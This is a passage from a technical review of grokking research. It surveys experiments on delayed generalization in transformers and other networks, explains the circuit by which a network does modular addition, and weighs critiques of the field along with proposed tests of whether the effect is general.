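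Their ratio is closely related to the share of the table in modular arithmetic. With 20 facts per entity, and 5% of the facts set aside for another test, each single fact can begin about 19 two-step facts. A ratio of 7.2 therefore covers about 38% of the possible combinations, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. In both settings, a larger share shortens the delay. Song and Ye also shortened the delay by enlarging the table at a fixed share, but enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not shorten it here. This may be because each new entity adds facts that even a general solution has to store.

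Wang and colleagues then examined the network's intermediate states by translating them into words and by swapping in states from altered questions to see whether the answer changed. In the fully trained network, the lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the linking entity (Ruth, in the example), and the upper layers used it to look up the second. The linking entity was already present when the network had just fit the training data, but it had little influence on the answer until the network began to generalize.

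This fits Varma's account of efficient circuits. A network that memorizes has to store all 314,000 training facts, whereas one that combines facts needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Stronger weight decay also made generalization occur earlier, as that account predicts.

The rule the network learned was still limited. Wang and colleagues had excluded 5% of the single facts from all the two-step training examples. The network learned these facts but could not combine them, even after two million training steps. Its upper layers had stored only the facts that served as a second step during training. When the task was instead to compare two entities by an attribute such as age, the network grokked and could also compare entities whose attributes had appeared in training only as single facts. For this task, it could look up both facts in the same layers, so it didn't need a second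 copy.

### Late success on harder tests

Other experiments found the delay only on a harder test. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. Two rules work for simple cases such as turning "The birds have left" into "Have the birds left?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second rule correctly turns "The birds that can sing have left" into "Have the birds that can sing left?" The 100,000 training sentences were consistent with both rules.

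Accuracy on new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences leveled off early. Accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules kept rising long afterward, from below 40% to nearly 90% on average over ten runs. On a second task, putting verbs into the right form, accuracy rose similarly, from below 50% to nearly 80%. Accuracy also improved late on a third task, matching nested brackets.

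Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. But these networks didn't grok by the definition used for modular arithmetic, because they generalized promptly to held-out sentences of the same kind. Two rules fitted the data, and the networks began to follow one of them consistently only late in training, much as Humayun's image classifiers became robust late. The result matters in practice because earlier researchers had stopped training when ordinary validation accuracy leveled off, and some had concluded that transformers can't learn the hierarchical rule at all.

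Murty and colleagues also varied the depth of the networks from two to ten layers, and those of intermediate depth generalized most often. The weights grew during training in all of the networks, so the size of the weights didn't distinguish those that generalized from those that didn't.

Dziri and colleagues also tested whether their multiplication model would eventually succeed outside the training range. Wang and colleagues' network failed a comparable test after more than 3,000 passes. Dziri and colleagues were also unlikely to see delayed generalization on ordinary held-out problems, because they trained on nearly every problem within their size limits, keeping only 10% for validation and 10% for testing. In modular arithmetic, networks that train on such a large share of the table generalize with little or no delay. Fine-tuning on a sparser sample might still produce grokking.

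### Questions based on Wikipedia

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to extend grokking research from invented facts to real ones. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. It has about 0.5 combined facts per single fact, far below the ratio of about 3.6 that they took from Wang and colleagues as the minimum for slow grokking. A network they trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly but never improved late on new combinations.

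They then used a language model to generate more data:

| Task | Original single facts | Original combined facts | Single facts after additions | Combined facts after additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two places | 120 | 60 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Chaining facts | 200 | 100 | 800 | 5,000 |

Training lasted up to 300,000 steps in batches of 512, which would be about 17,000 passes through the enlarged comparison data. On comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, the network reached 96% accuracy on facts it had never seen combined, compared with 59% for a network trained without the added data. On questions that required chaining facts, it reached 93% on familiar facts but only 7% on facts it had never seen combined. Training on full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements brought only modest gains on new combinations.

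Abramov and colleagues conclude that grokking is "not an artifact confined to contrived toy datasets", but their experiment supports a weaker claim. More than 99% of the combined comparison facts were synthetic, and the researchers deliberately added enough of them to exceed the threshold for grokking. They also reported the best of three runs, although they say the runs differed by only one or two percentage points. When trained on only the original data, which is closest to what a practitioner would have, the model memorized the facts and did not later generalize.

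Too few combined facts can leave a network stuck at memorization, while Wang and colleagues found that very many remove the delay between memorization and generalization. Grokking occurs between these extremes, and the Wikipedia questions included too few combined facts to reach that range.

### The same curve without the same circuit

A late rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to combine facts in the intended way. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of synthetic facts but a transformer that reuses one set of weights across its layers. The second reasoning step can then draw on the same stored facts as the first, so this design can learn to combine facts it has only seen separately.

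The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. By 300,000, it consistently produced the right linking entity for the set-aside facts, but it took about a million steps to reliably use that entity to reach the answer. He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each set-aside fact with a familiar one, with the set-aside fact as the first step in some questions and the second step in others. The network now reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. They conclude that grokking had only extended the network's existing way of reasoning from familiar facts to rarely practiced ones.

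In another run, they added questions that used the set-aside facts only as a second step. Accuracy again rose late, but the correct linking entity didn't appear in the middle layers. They call this network "fake grokked". To see whether the difference mattered, they taught each network 2,000 new single facts and asked questions that combined them with old ones:

| Network | New fact as the first step | New fact as the second step |
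|---|---|---|
| Long training, correct linking entity | Usually found the linking entity and completed the answer at once | Found the linking entity but failed to complete the answer |
| Added questions in both positions, correct linking entity | Same | Same |
| "Fake grokked" | Memorized the new fact but couldn't combine it | Memorized the new fact but couldn't combine it |

Long training therefore gave no advantage over better data, and even the networks with the intended circuit had not learned a rule they could apply freely to new facts. He and colleagues tested only a few ways of adding data and only transformers that share weights. But their "fake grokked" network shows that researchers cannot reliably infer the mechanism from the accuracy curve, which is often all they report for larger models.

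### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have also reported grokking in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method often reuses a limited set of problems. Performance can stay flat and then jump, as it does in grokking, but this counts as grokking only if the model had already mastered its training problems before the jump.

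Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 742 programming puzzles based on a Flash game. The model wrote programs in a notation the researchers had invented, and at the start it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts. It learned nothing when rewarded only for complete solutions, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

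During that plateau, the model was failing on its training puzzles, so there was no gap between training and test performance for later training to close. The plateau probably lasted because the model had too few successes to learn from. Each step covered 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model sees less than one success per step on average. Once one in ten succeeds, it sees about 77. Learning can therefore speed up sharply without any earlier memorization. Saving and reusing successful attempts made the jump happen earlier, which supports this explanation.

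Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, give a mathematical account of such plateaus. In their simplified transformer, each problem is a chain of steps, and longer chains are harder. If the training set includes lengths that increase gradually, progress on short chains makes slightly longer ones learnable. If the next length is many times longer, the reward stalls until the model is good enough to succeed on it occasionally. They call the jump that follows "grokking-type". The delay is again in solving the training problems, and a better mix of difficulties prevents it.

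The closest case to a real gap between fitting the training data and generalizing comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single problem. With one geometry problem, training accuracy leveled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. With an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, the late gain was 3.4 points. By the end of that run, the model's answers to the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

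The researchers distinguish this from grokking because weight decay made no significant difference. That reason is weak, since networks can also grok without weight decay. A better reason is that training must have mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Before training, it could carry out nearly every step of the sail problem. Training it for 20 steps just to vary its output, with no reward for correct answers, raised its score on one test from 36.0% to 63.4%. A single problem could also hardly have taught it the mathematics needed for six tests.

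The late gains also disappeared when the researchers trained on a more ordinary dataset of 1,209 problems. Unlike in grokking, where training accuracy levels off first, test accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 steps while training accuracy was still rising after 2,000.

### Will scarce text make grokking more important?

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that if the limited supply of high-quality human text prevents developers from adding more, they may train for longer on what they have, in the hope that the model groks. They also list other options, including more efficient architectures, more computation when the model answers a question, and synthetic data.

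For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Repeating a dataset of one billion tokens 1,000 times means processing a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth of what the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model processed in training. Repeating Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens 1,000 times would take 1,000 times as much compute as the original run. Making roughly as many passes as Wang and colleagues needed for two-step facts is therefore conceivable for a small specialist dataset but not for a whole pretraining dataset.

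Having too few examples of a rule can also prevent grokking. Repeating those examples doesn't add the missing combinations, so the model may keep relying on memorization however long it trains, as results on the original Wikipedia questions suggest.

Adding examples that use the rule is usually better than long training, where possible. It removed the delay for Wang and colleagues and cut training by about two-thirds for He and colleagues. But to generate such examples, a developer generally has to know the rule already or have another model that has learned it. Long training is more attractive when the rule is unknown, new data are expensive, and there are just enough existing examples for a model to learn the rule.

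Wang and colleagues built a harder comparison task, in which a model had to find two other entities that linked the pair being compared. Their small grokked transformer answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, scored at most 37.3% when given the facts in their prompts, and guessing would score about 33%. The comparison favors the small transformer because it had trained on those facts at length, but it shows that prolonged training can enable a model to use facts in ways that reading them in a prompt did not.

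## Is grokking worth studying if it is rare?

Grokking may still be worth studying even though nobody needs it to train a useful model and the clearest cases still come from small networks and synthetic data. The strongest argument for studying it rests partly on counterexamples. If one network overfits for a long time and then generalizes, it refutes any theory that rules this out, however rare such networks are.

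Small cases also let researchers be thorough. The addition table modulo 113 has 12,769 entries, so they can test a network on all of them, repeat the training with little compute, and compare what they find inside the network with a rule they already know. They can't make that comparison for photographs of cats, because nobody can write down the rule for recognizing a cat.

### How a network adds on a circle

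Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to a complete account of a grokked network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table, with a weight decay of 1. The network fitted its training data quickly but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs. They worked out from its weights how it added.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and going past the top of the circle has the same effect as keeping only the remainder. For a number *a*, the network's embedding supplies sin(*wa*) and cos(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Later layers combine the values for *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

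cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The last layer uses these to give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

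Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%, so what remained of the network's other computations was slightly harmful. Blocking the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

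### Progress during the plateau

Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before performance does. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies contribute to the scores, and it falls as the general rule develops. Excluded loss is the training loss when everything except those frequencies contributes. It rises when the network stops relying on memorization. Together they divide the run into three phases:

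| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network spent 8,000 epochs building the circuit that would solve the task, and the loss curves showed almost no sign of it. Test loss dropped only afterward, when weight decay removed the memorized solution. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never began to form.

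These measurements ruled out at least one explanation, Beren Millidge's 2022 suggestion that training might wander at random among solutions that fit the data until it came across one that generalizes. A random walk would not produce the steady progress toward one particular algorithm that the measurements showed.

Studying grokking can also teach us about networks that don't grok. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the table, the delay disappeared, but the networks still learned to add with sines and cosines. (The fit was looser in the run on 80% of the table, where the key frequencies accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.) The delay made the circuit easier to study, but the circuit can form without it. This doesn't show that the networks that learned without a delay went through the same three phases.

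In another experiment, a transformer learned to add five-digit numbers and saw new problems at every step. Training and test loss fell together, so there was no grokking. But when plotted separately, the loss for each digit of the answer had its own sudden drop, and one of those drops was invisible in the average. With only 700 training problems, the same task produced grokking.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took a great deal of manual work and apply only to small networks on one task. The measures also cannot predict when a network will generalize, partly because researchers must know the final frequencies before they can calculate either loss, and these vary between runs. Five networks trained on addition modulo 109 ended up with five different sets of frequencies. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay learned the task without concentrating their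 embeddings on a few frequencies.

### Progress measures since 2023

Later researchers have looked for measures that don't require knowing the algorithm in advance. According to the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one of the main candidates is the local learning coefficient. It estimates how freely the weights can change without raising the loss much, which gives an idea of how complex the network's current solution is. In transformers, its curve changes direction at about the times known structures form. A version calculated for individual attention heads led researchers to a previously unknown circuit for common word combinations in a two-layer transformer. But the calculation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have so far applied the single-head version only to toy models.

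Another method groups training examples by the shape of their loss curves. It can reveal abilities that a model learns abruptly while its total loss declines smoothly, as the separate curves for each digit did in five-digit addition.

The review also describes an experiment that tested for cause as well as timing. When researchers suppressed the attention patterns that track grammar in a language model, the model acquired the corresponding ability later, so the internal change contributed to the visible one. In controlled experiments on induction heads, many heads developed gradually and their effects added up to a sharp jump, which is similar to what was found in modular addition.

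Nobody has convincingly used such a measure to predict a jump before it happens. As the review points out, nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, choose a quantity that would have signaled the change, and then calculate it for saved checkpoints. Some forecasts are made in advance, but they rely on other information. In one case, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This method is useful, but it draws little on restricted or excluded loss.

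Grokking researchers keep proposing new signals. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of the field's metrics, cites candidates based on topology, spectral entropy and the synchronization of circuits, among others. As the field's most careful critics complain, a signal that works for one more arithmetic network is of limited interest unless it also works elsewhere.

### Useful and useless explanations

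Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking hardly matters in practice. They still want researchers to study it, but to stop treating it as a puzzle to solve for its own sake.

Researchers have put considerable effort into studying grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that, if trained alone, could perform as well as the large one after training. By June 2025, the papers that introduced these three topics had collected a combined 7,272 citations. At NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences, 149 main-track papers mentioned at least one of the three.

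If an effect caused trouble in real systems, even a narrow explanation could help engineers fix it. But when an effect rarely occurs there, Jeffares and van der Schaar see little use in what they call a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, which fits the effect and predicts nothing else. They prefer researchers to use the effect to test broad explanatory theories. Their main example is double descent, which appeared to contradict the textbook view that held-out error keeps rising with model size once it starts to rise. That view influences how large a model people are willing to train.

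An explanation can be true without being useful. In principle, we already have a perfect account of any network, because we can calculate every activation and every weight change. We can predict grokking exactly from this account, but we learn nothing general from it.

Their parody makes the same point with prime numbers. They rounded all the weights in a network to whole numbers and counted how many were prime. Averaged over ten runs, the count rose with test accuracy in the modular arithmetic setup of 2022 and followed double descent in a separate experiment. They then proposed, in mock seriousness, that training might favor prime weights because of hidden symmetries in the data.

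The real reason is in the paper's appendix. The weights in the grokking experiment start close to zero and round to 0. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, but as the weights grow, more of them round to primes such as 2, 3 and 5. So the count of primes indirectly measures the size of the weights. In the double descent experiment, the count also rises because larger networks have more weights.

The parody is close to the serious literature, because *Omnigrok* also explains grokking by the size of the weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on weight size might be too narrow to be useful. The parody also gives a reason to be cautious about early-warning signals, because many quantities change while a network learns to generalize, and one of them can follow test accuracy closely without having anything to do with the cause.

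Removing the key frequencies ruins the network's answers, which supports the measures of Nanda and colleagues. The prime count was never tested this way. The measures are narrow, but Jeffares and van der Schaar value the work for a more general lesson, that researchers who see a surprising jump should look for a better measure of the steady progress underneath.

### Can anyone tell in advance what will be useful?

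They answer three objections to their position. The first is that curiosity is reason enough to do research. They don't dispute this for pure mathematics or philosophy, but they argue that most people in deep learning want their work to be of some use eventually. They cite an analysis of the values expressed in machine learning papers, in which 96% of papers appealed to performance and over half to real-world applications. This is a fair description of the field, but someone who is simply curious about grokking has no reason to be persuaded by it.

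Another objection is that researchers already know this. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that many papers on such effects don't act on that knowledge, though they admit that this judgment is subjective.

The third objection, that nobody can know beforehand which theories will be useful, is more serious. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that an uncertain estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies depend on such estimates all the time. But funders' reliance on these estimates doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. Jeffares and van der Schaar also observe that much of the practical value of work on these effects came as a by-product. If so, a strict test of usefulness at the start might have excluded some of the projects they now praise.

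Most of their recommendations would improve the research whichever side is right. They want researchers to catalog where an effect occurs, from the simplest setting to the most complex, and to share code so that other teams don't have to reproduce the effect from scratch. They also recommend comparing rival explanations directly, publishing negative results and registering predictions before running experiments. Their checklist includes a question especially relevant to grokking, namely what an explanation predicts beyond the setup it was developed for. Varma's theory of efficient circuits does fairly well here, since it predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it. Researchers have yet to test most early-warning signals in a comparable way.

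### Ridge regression as a stepping stone

*To Grok Grokking*, which contains the proof of grokking in ridge regression, cites this position in its survey of related work. Xu, Vardi and Safran summarize in one sentence the view that such effects may appear only in very specific situations, and they don't argue against it. At the end of the paper, they justify their own research by calling linear regression "a controlled environment" in which they can isolate the effect of each training setting, and they hope it will be "a stepping stone" toward understanding modern networks.

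If the purpose of studying grokking is to separate causes, it doesn't matter much how often it occurs elsewhere, provided that the findings carry over. One test of this used a network with one layer of fixed random ReLU features. Reducing weight decay delayed generalization, and using a smaller training set made the network fit the training data sooner, as in ridge regression. Larger starting weights, however, mostly widened the gap between training and test loss without prolonging the delay much.

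They also tried to prove that a network trained with weight decay would grok by moving from lazy to rich training, which is how many researchers explain the delay in real networks. Even when the network only had to learn to output zero, they couldn't prove that it would keep doing badly on new data after fitting its training data. For now, their work is a step toward understanding other simple models rather than real networks.

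### Would ordinary networks teach as much?

Pope admired the analysis of modular addition but doubted that studying grokking was a better use of researchers' time than studying CIFAR10 or TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training small language models. He also pointed to more realistic examples of sudden changes, including induction heads and OpenFold. OpenFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and during training its predictions expand from a point to a line, then to a plane, and then into three dimensions.

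Grokking's rarity is a strong objection to studying it as a model of sudden change in general, since researchers could instead study induction heads, which form suddenly in language models that people use. The objection is weaker when researchers use grokking to develop methods for explaining networks. A team that claims to have found the algorithm in a modular addition network can check it against every possible input. A team studying a protein model or a photograph classifier has no complete set of correct answers to check against, so a plausible but wrong explanation is harder to catch.

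Grokking is also easier to study because the experiments often need little compute, but some need a lot. He et al. found one way of adding data that produced "fake grokking", in which accuracy rose late without the expected circuit. They couldn't search systematically for other ways because their runs often took more than a million steps.

Toy results can also mislead. In modular addition with weight decay, the weights shrink as the network generalizes. The weights grew, however, in the transformers that Murty and colleagues trained on sentences, and in Fan's deep image classifiers their total size poorly predicted when generalization would occur. Someone who had studied only modular addition would have no reason to doubt that shrinking weights cause generalization. Modular addition also has a single rule for the network to find, so the division into three phases may not hold in a language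 model with many overlapping circuits.

### What has transferred

One way to judge the value claim is by its products. Some have already proved useful outside modular arithmetic, and others haven't:

| Product of grokking research | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The idea that internal changes can come before a jump in performance | Holds in some language models, for grammar and factual recall |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Specific to one algorithm |
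| Early warnings of a jump | Almost always retrospective |
| Training past the point where validation accuracy levels off | Better handling of sentence structure; greater robustness in some image classifiers |
| StableMax, the replacement for softmax | Lower accuracy on ImageNet and WikiText-103 |
| ⊥Grad, the change to the optimizer | Higher accuracy on CIFAR-100, no clear gain on the other three datasets |
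| Formulas for the length of the delay | Similar trends in small ReLU networks; no demonstration in large-scale pretraining |

The ideas from grokking research have proved more widely applicable than its tools. Jeffares and van der Schaar count StableMax among the benefits of this research, but the explanation that motivated it, softmax collapse, has held up better than StableMax itself, since softmax collapse also occurs outside arithmetic tasks.

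The advice to keep training is more obviously useful, as Murty's sentence experiments showed. Researchers can easily stop training too early if they rely on one test set to decide when a network has finished learning.

Methods for speeding up grokking are harder to justify, because they shorten a delay that most practitioners never see. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) lists several, including amplifying part of the gradient and copying embeddings from a weaker model into a stronger one. When an engineer asked Pope whether it was worth seeking grokking to improve a model, he advised aiming for immediate generalization instead. The methods have a more plausible use in the setting *When Data Falls Short* considers, where data are scarce and their distribution has shifted, so a practitioner can't simply collect more examples.

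## What evidence would settle whether grokking is general?

The tools and ideas that came out of grokking research bear on the value claim. The prevalence and mechanism claims need experiments that could come out either way, and researchers have carried out only parts of them:

| Test | Result that would favor generality | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey ordinary training recipes, with the test set and thresholds chosen beforehand | A long delay on held-out data in a fair share of runs | Held-out performance levels off soon after training performance in nearly all runs |
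| Train one family of models on the same text for more and more passes | Held-out loss rises, then falls again with further passes | Held-out loss rises and stays high, even in very long runs |
| Take a change that removes the delay in modular arithmetic and apply it to ordinary training | Faster generalization, where the theory predicts it | No gain, or one that ordinary tuning would also give |
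| Use small runs to forecast where a delay starts or stops in new settings | The forecasts hold on new tasks | Every new task needs newly fitted formulas |

The survey and the repeated text test the prevalence claim. The interventions and forecasts mainly test the mechanism claim.

### A survey that could fail

For the survey, researchers would take recipes already used to train useful models. Before training, they would decide which levels of loss and accuracy count as fitting the training data and which count as generalizing. They would draw the held-out examples at random from the same source as the training data, and continue training far beyond the usual stopping point.

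Papyan and colleagues did much of this kind of survey. They trained 21 combinations of network and image dataset past zero training error, and test accuracy barely improved. That counts against the claim that grokking is common, but only for delays short enough to fit within their runs. The best-known grokking network of 2022 took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to fit its training data. A classifier that fits its training images in 50 epochs would need 50,000 epochs to match that, and Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 on CIFAR10. A survey can only rule out delays up to some multiple of the fitting time, so it should report that multiple.

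The evidence would also need to cover many training recipes. If none of 21 independently chosen recipes showed delayed generalization, the true share of recipes that do could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 recipes, again with none showing a delay.

The researchers must also choose the test set beforehand. After Papyan's ResNet reached zero training error, its accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images rose by 0.72 percentage points, so at least 72 images changed from wrong to right. On a test set of only those images, accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% after the network had fitted its training data. That curve would look like grokking, although accuracy on the full test set barely changed.

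Further training changes some answers in almost any run, so a search for a test set that shows a delay will almost always find one, and finding one proves little. This objection applies less to adversarial images, which matter in practice, than to the question groups behind the claim of local grokking. Li and colleagues chose those groups much as one would choose the 72 images. One safeguard is to pick the late examples from some runs and measure the delay in new runs with different random seeds. If the same examples are late again, networks do learn them late, even if the dataset as a whole shows no delay.

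### One training run, two outcomes

Amir proves that observing the training more closely does not remove the need to choose test data. A simple version of the argument uses a model that outputs a weighted sum of its two inputs, with both weights starting at zero. The model trains on the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the right answer to both is 1. Under gradient flow, both weights follow 1 − e^(−*t*), and the training loss falls from 1 to 0.01 by about *t* = 2.3.

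Suppose the test consists of one new input, and any positive output counts as correct. If the input is (1, 1), the output is positive as soon as training starts, so there is no delay. If the input is (−1, −1), the output is always negative, and the model never generalizes. The weights, gradients and training loss are identical in both cases, so no formula based only on them can predict both outcomes.

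The example is extreme because the second test contradicts what the training data suggest. But the choice of test data also affected timing in the earlier model with one fast and one slow direction, where changing only that data shortened the delay from about 23,000 units of time to zero.

Prediction is still possible, but it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. That assumption is safe in modular arithmetic, where both come from the same table, but much less safe when researchers train a language model on web pages and test it on exam questions.

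Amir therefore proposes a measurement protocol that includes information about the test distribution, for instance from an independent sample. Once the training loss is low, researchers would record three quantities. With accuracy levels of 10% and 90%, these would be:

- **Delay:** the time from reaching low training loss to reaching 10% test accuracy.
- **Width:** the time test accuracy takes to rise from 10% to 90%.
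- **Change in test error:** how much the average squared error on test data falls during that rise.

Delay, width and change in error together help to separate different kinds of grokking. In Amir's classification example, the delay is long, but the width and the change in error are both close to zero. In Nanda's modular addition network, however, test loss dropped steeply when the network generalized, so examples crossing a threshold don't fully explain the grokking there.

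The lower accuracy level has to be above chance. A model that guesses on two-option questions already scores 50%, so a lower level of 10% would always give a delay of zero.

The full protocol also estimates how strongly training moves the model's outputs in a given direction, and how strongly that movement affects its answers on test data. Researchers could make these estimates without storing the enormous matrices involved. But they would have to repeat calculations along the whole training run many times, so it is more realistic to start with small networks.

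### More passes over the same text

The repetition test starts with one-pass training, where a long delay is unlikely, and adds passes until a long delay appears. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) covered the lower end of the range. It trained language models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text, and compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on new text.

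Training on the same text a second time helped nearly as much as training on new text. After four or five passes in short runs, and about ten in the longest, repeated tokens helped half as much as new ones on average. In a separate series with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This fits the finding that larger models memorize sooner.

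These results show where overfitting begins, but grokking also requires a later fall in held-out loss. Sixteen passes may be too few to see one, since Wang's network for combining two facts needed more than 1,100.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, went up to 100 passes, training a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Held-out loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at the 16th pass and rose for the rest of the run. This is the best evidence so far that heavy repetition of ordinary text leads to overfitting without recovery. But the run may have been unable to show a recovery, for three reasons:

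- **Length.** Chen and colleagues assume that loss keeps rising once it has started to, so they see no need to train for longer. But in the division run of 2022, held-out loss kept rising while training time grew a thousandfold, and only then fell. Between passes 16 and 100, training time grew only about sixfold.
- **Weight decay.** With their settings, weight decay would need about 35,000 steps to halve the weights if nothing else changed them. The run was shorter than that unless each batch held fewer than about 215,000 tokens.
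- **Capacity.** A loss of 4 means that each token carries about 5.8 bits the model can't predict, so memorizing the whole text would take about 430 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 540 million, so the text would fill 80% of its capacity. In modular division, consistent delays began only when the data filled about 40% or less.

Ordinary text also has no rule that predicts every word, so memorizing it always lowers the training loss further than general knowledge of the language can, much as copying does for diffusion models. A fairer test would mix in material that follows a rule, such as sums or two-step facts, and hold out some examples of it for testing. Researchers could increase the number of passes from one to several thousand and record accuracy on the sums or facts separately from the loss on the text. They would have to keep the order of the repeats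 the same, because Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of text several times in a row did much more harm than spreading the repeats out.

Fine-tuning is a more promising place to look. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models learn from long worked solutions, repeating examples can help more than adding new ones. Developers commonly make two to five passes over such data, so a test would only need to add more passes. A benefit from repetition isn't enough to show grokking, since held-out performance might improve steadily from the first pass.

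### Carrying an intervention over to ordinary training

Researchers know many ways to shorten the delay before generalization in small experiments. *Grokfast* (2024) amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, which cuts the number of training steps needed by a factor of up to 50. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) uses SignGD, an optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. On an arithmetic task without weight decay, test accuracy reached about 90% with SignGD but stayed near zero with Adam, the standard optimizer.

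*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares Grokfast and ⊥Grad with GrokAlign, the penalty on sensitivity to small input changes, and finds that GrokAlign speeds up grokking the most. But all its experiments use settings where networks grok. They show how to shorten the delay but don't test the mechanism claim, which depends on whether ordinary training contains the same slow process when no delay is visible.

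Prieto and colleagues came closer to testing this when they tried ⊥Grad on ordinary image and text data, where it rarely helped.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, which is the starting point for Amir's work, report a more positive result. They derive a rule for which weights to update at each step. Let *μ* be the average gradient for one weight over a batch of *b* examples, and *σ*² the variance between examples. The optimizer changes the weight only if

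*μ*² > *σ*² / (*b* − 1)

With 101 examples and a variance of 1, the average gradient would have to exceed 0.1 in size. Below that, the gradients vary too much across examples to indicate which way the weight should move, and the update would mostly fit noise.

This rule made grokking five times as fast. It also reduced memorization in networks that solve physics equations, and it improved the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences when some of those preferences were wrong. The theory's rule therefore helped both inside and outside grokking experiments, as the mechanism claim predicts. However, the other problems also involved noise or memorization. If the rule helps by suppressing noise, its advantage should shrink on large, clean datasets, and testing it on them would show how much of ordinary training the theory covers.

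A speedup alone is weak evidence, because a better optimizer can speed up almost anything. A stronger test would use an equally well-tuned baseline and check a prediction that only the theory makes. For example, Varma's theory of efficient circuits implies that weight decay should work against memorization. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the largest models it studied, weight decay was slightly aligned with memorization on average. It also suggests that memorization and generalization develop in parallel. Both findings count against extending the theory directly from modular addition to pretraining.

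### Forecasts from early training

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) looked for a sign of later generalization in the first 400 steps. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on addition modulo 97 and on the S5 permutations. For many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated early on, after filtering out its gradual decline, and compared this with validation accuracy at step 10,000.

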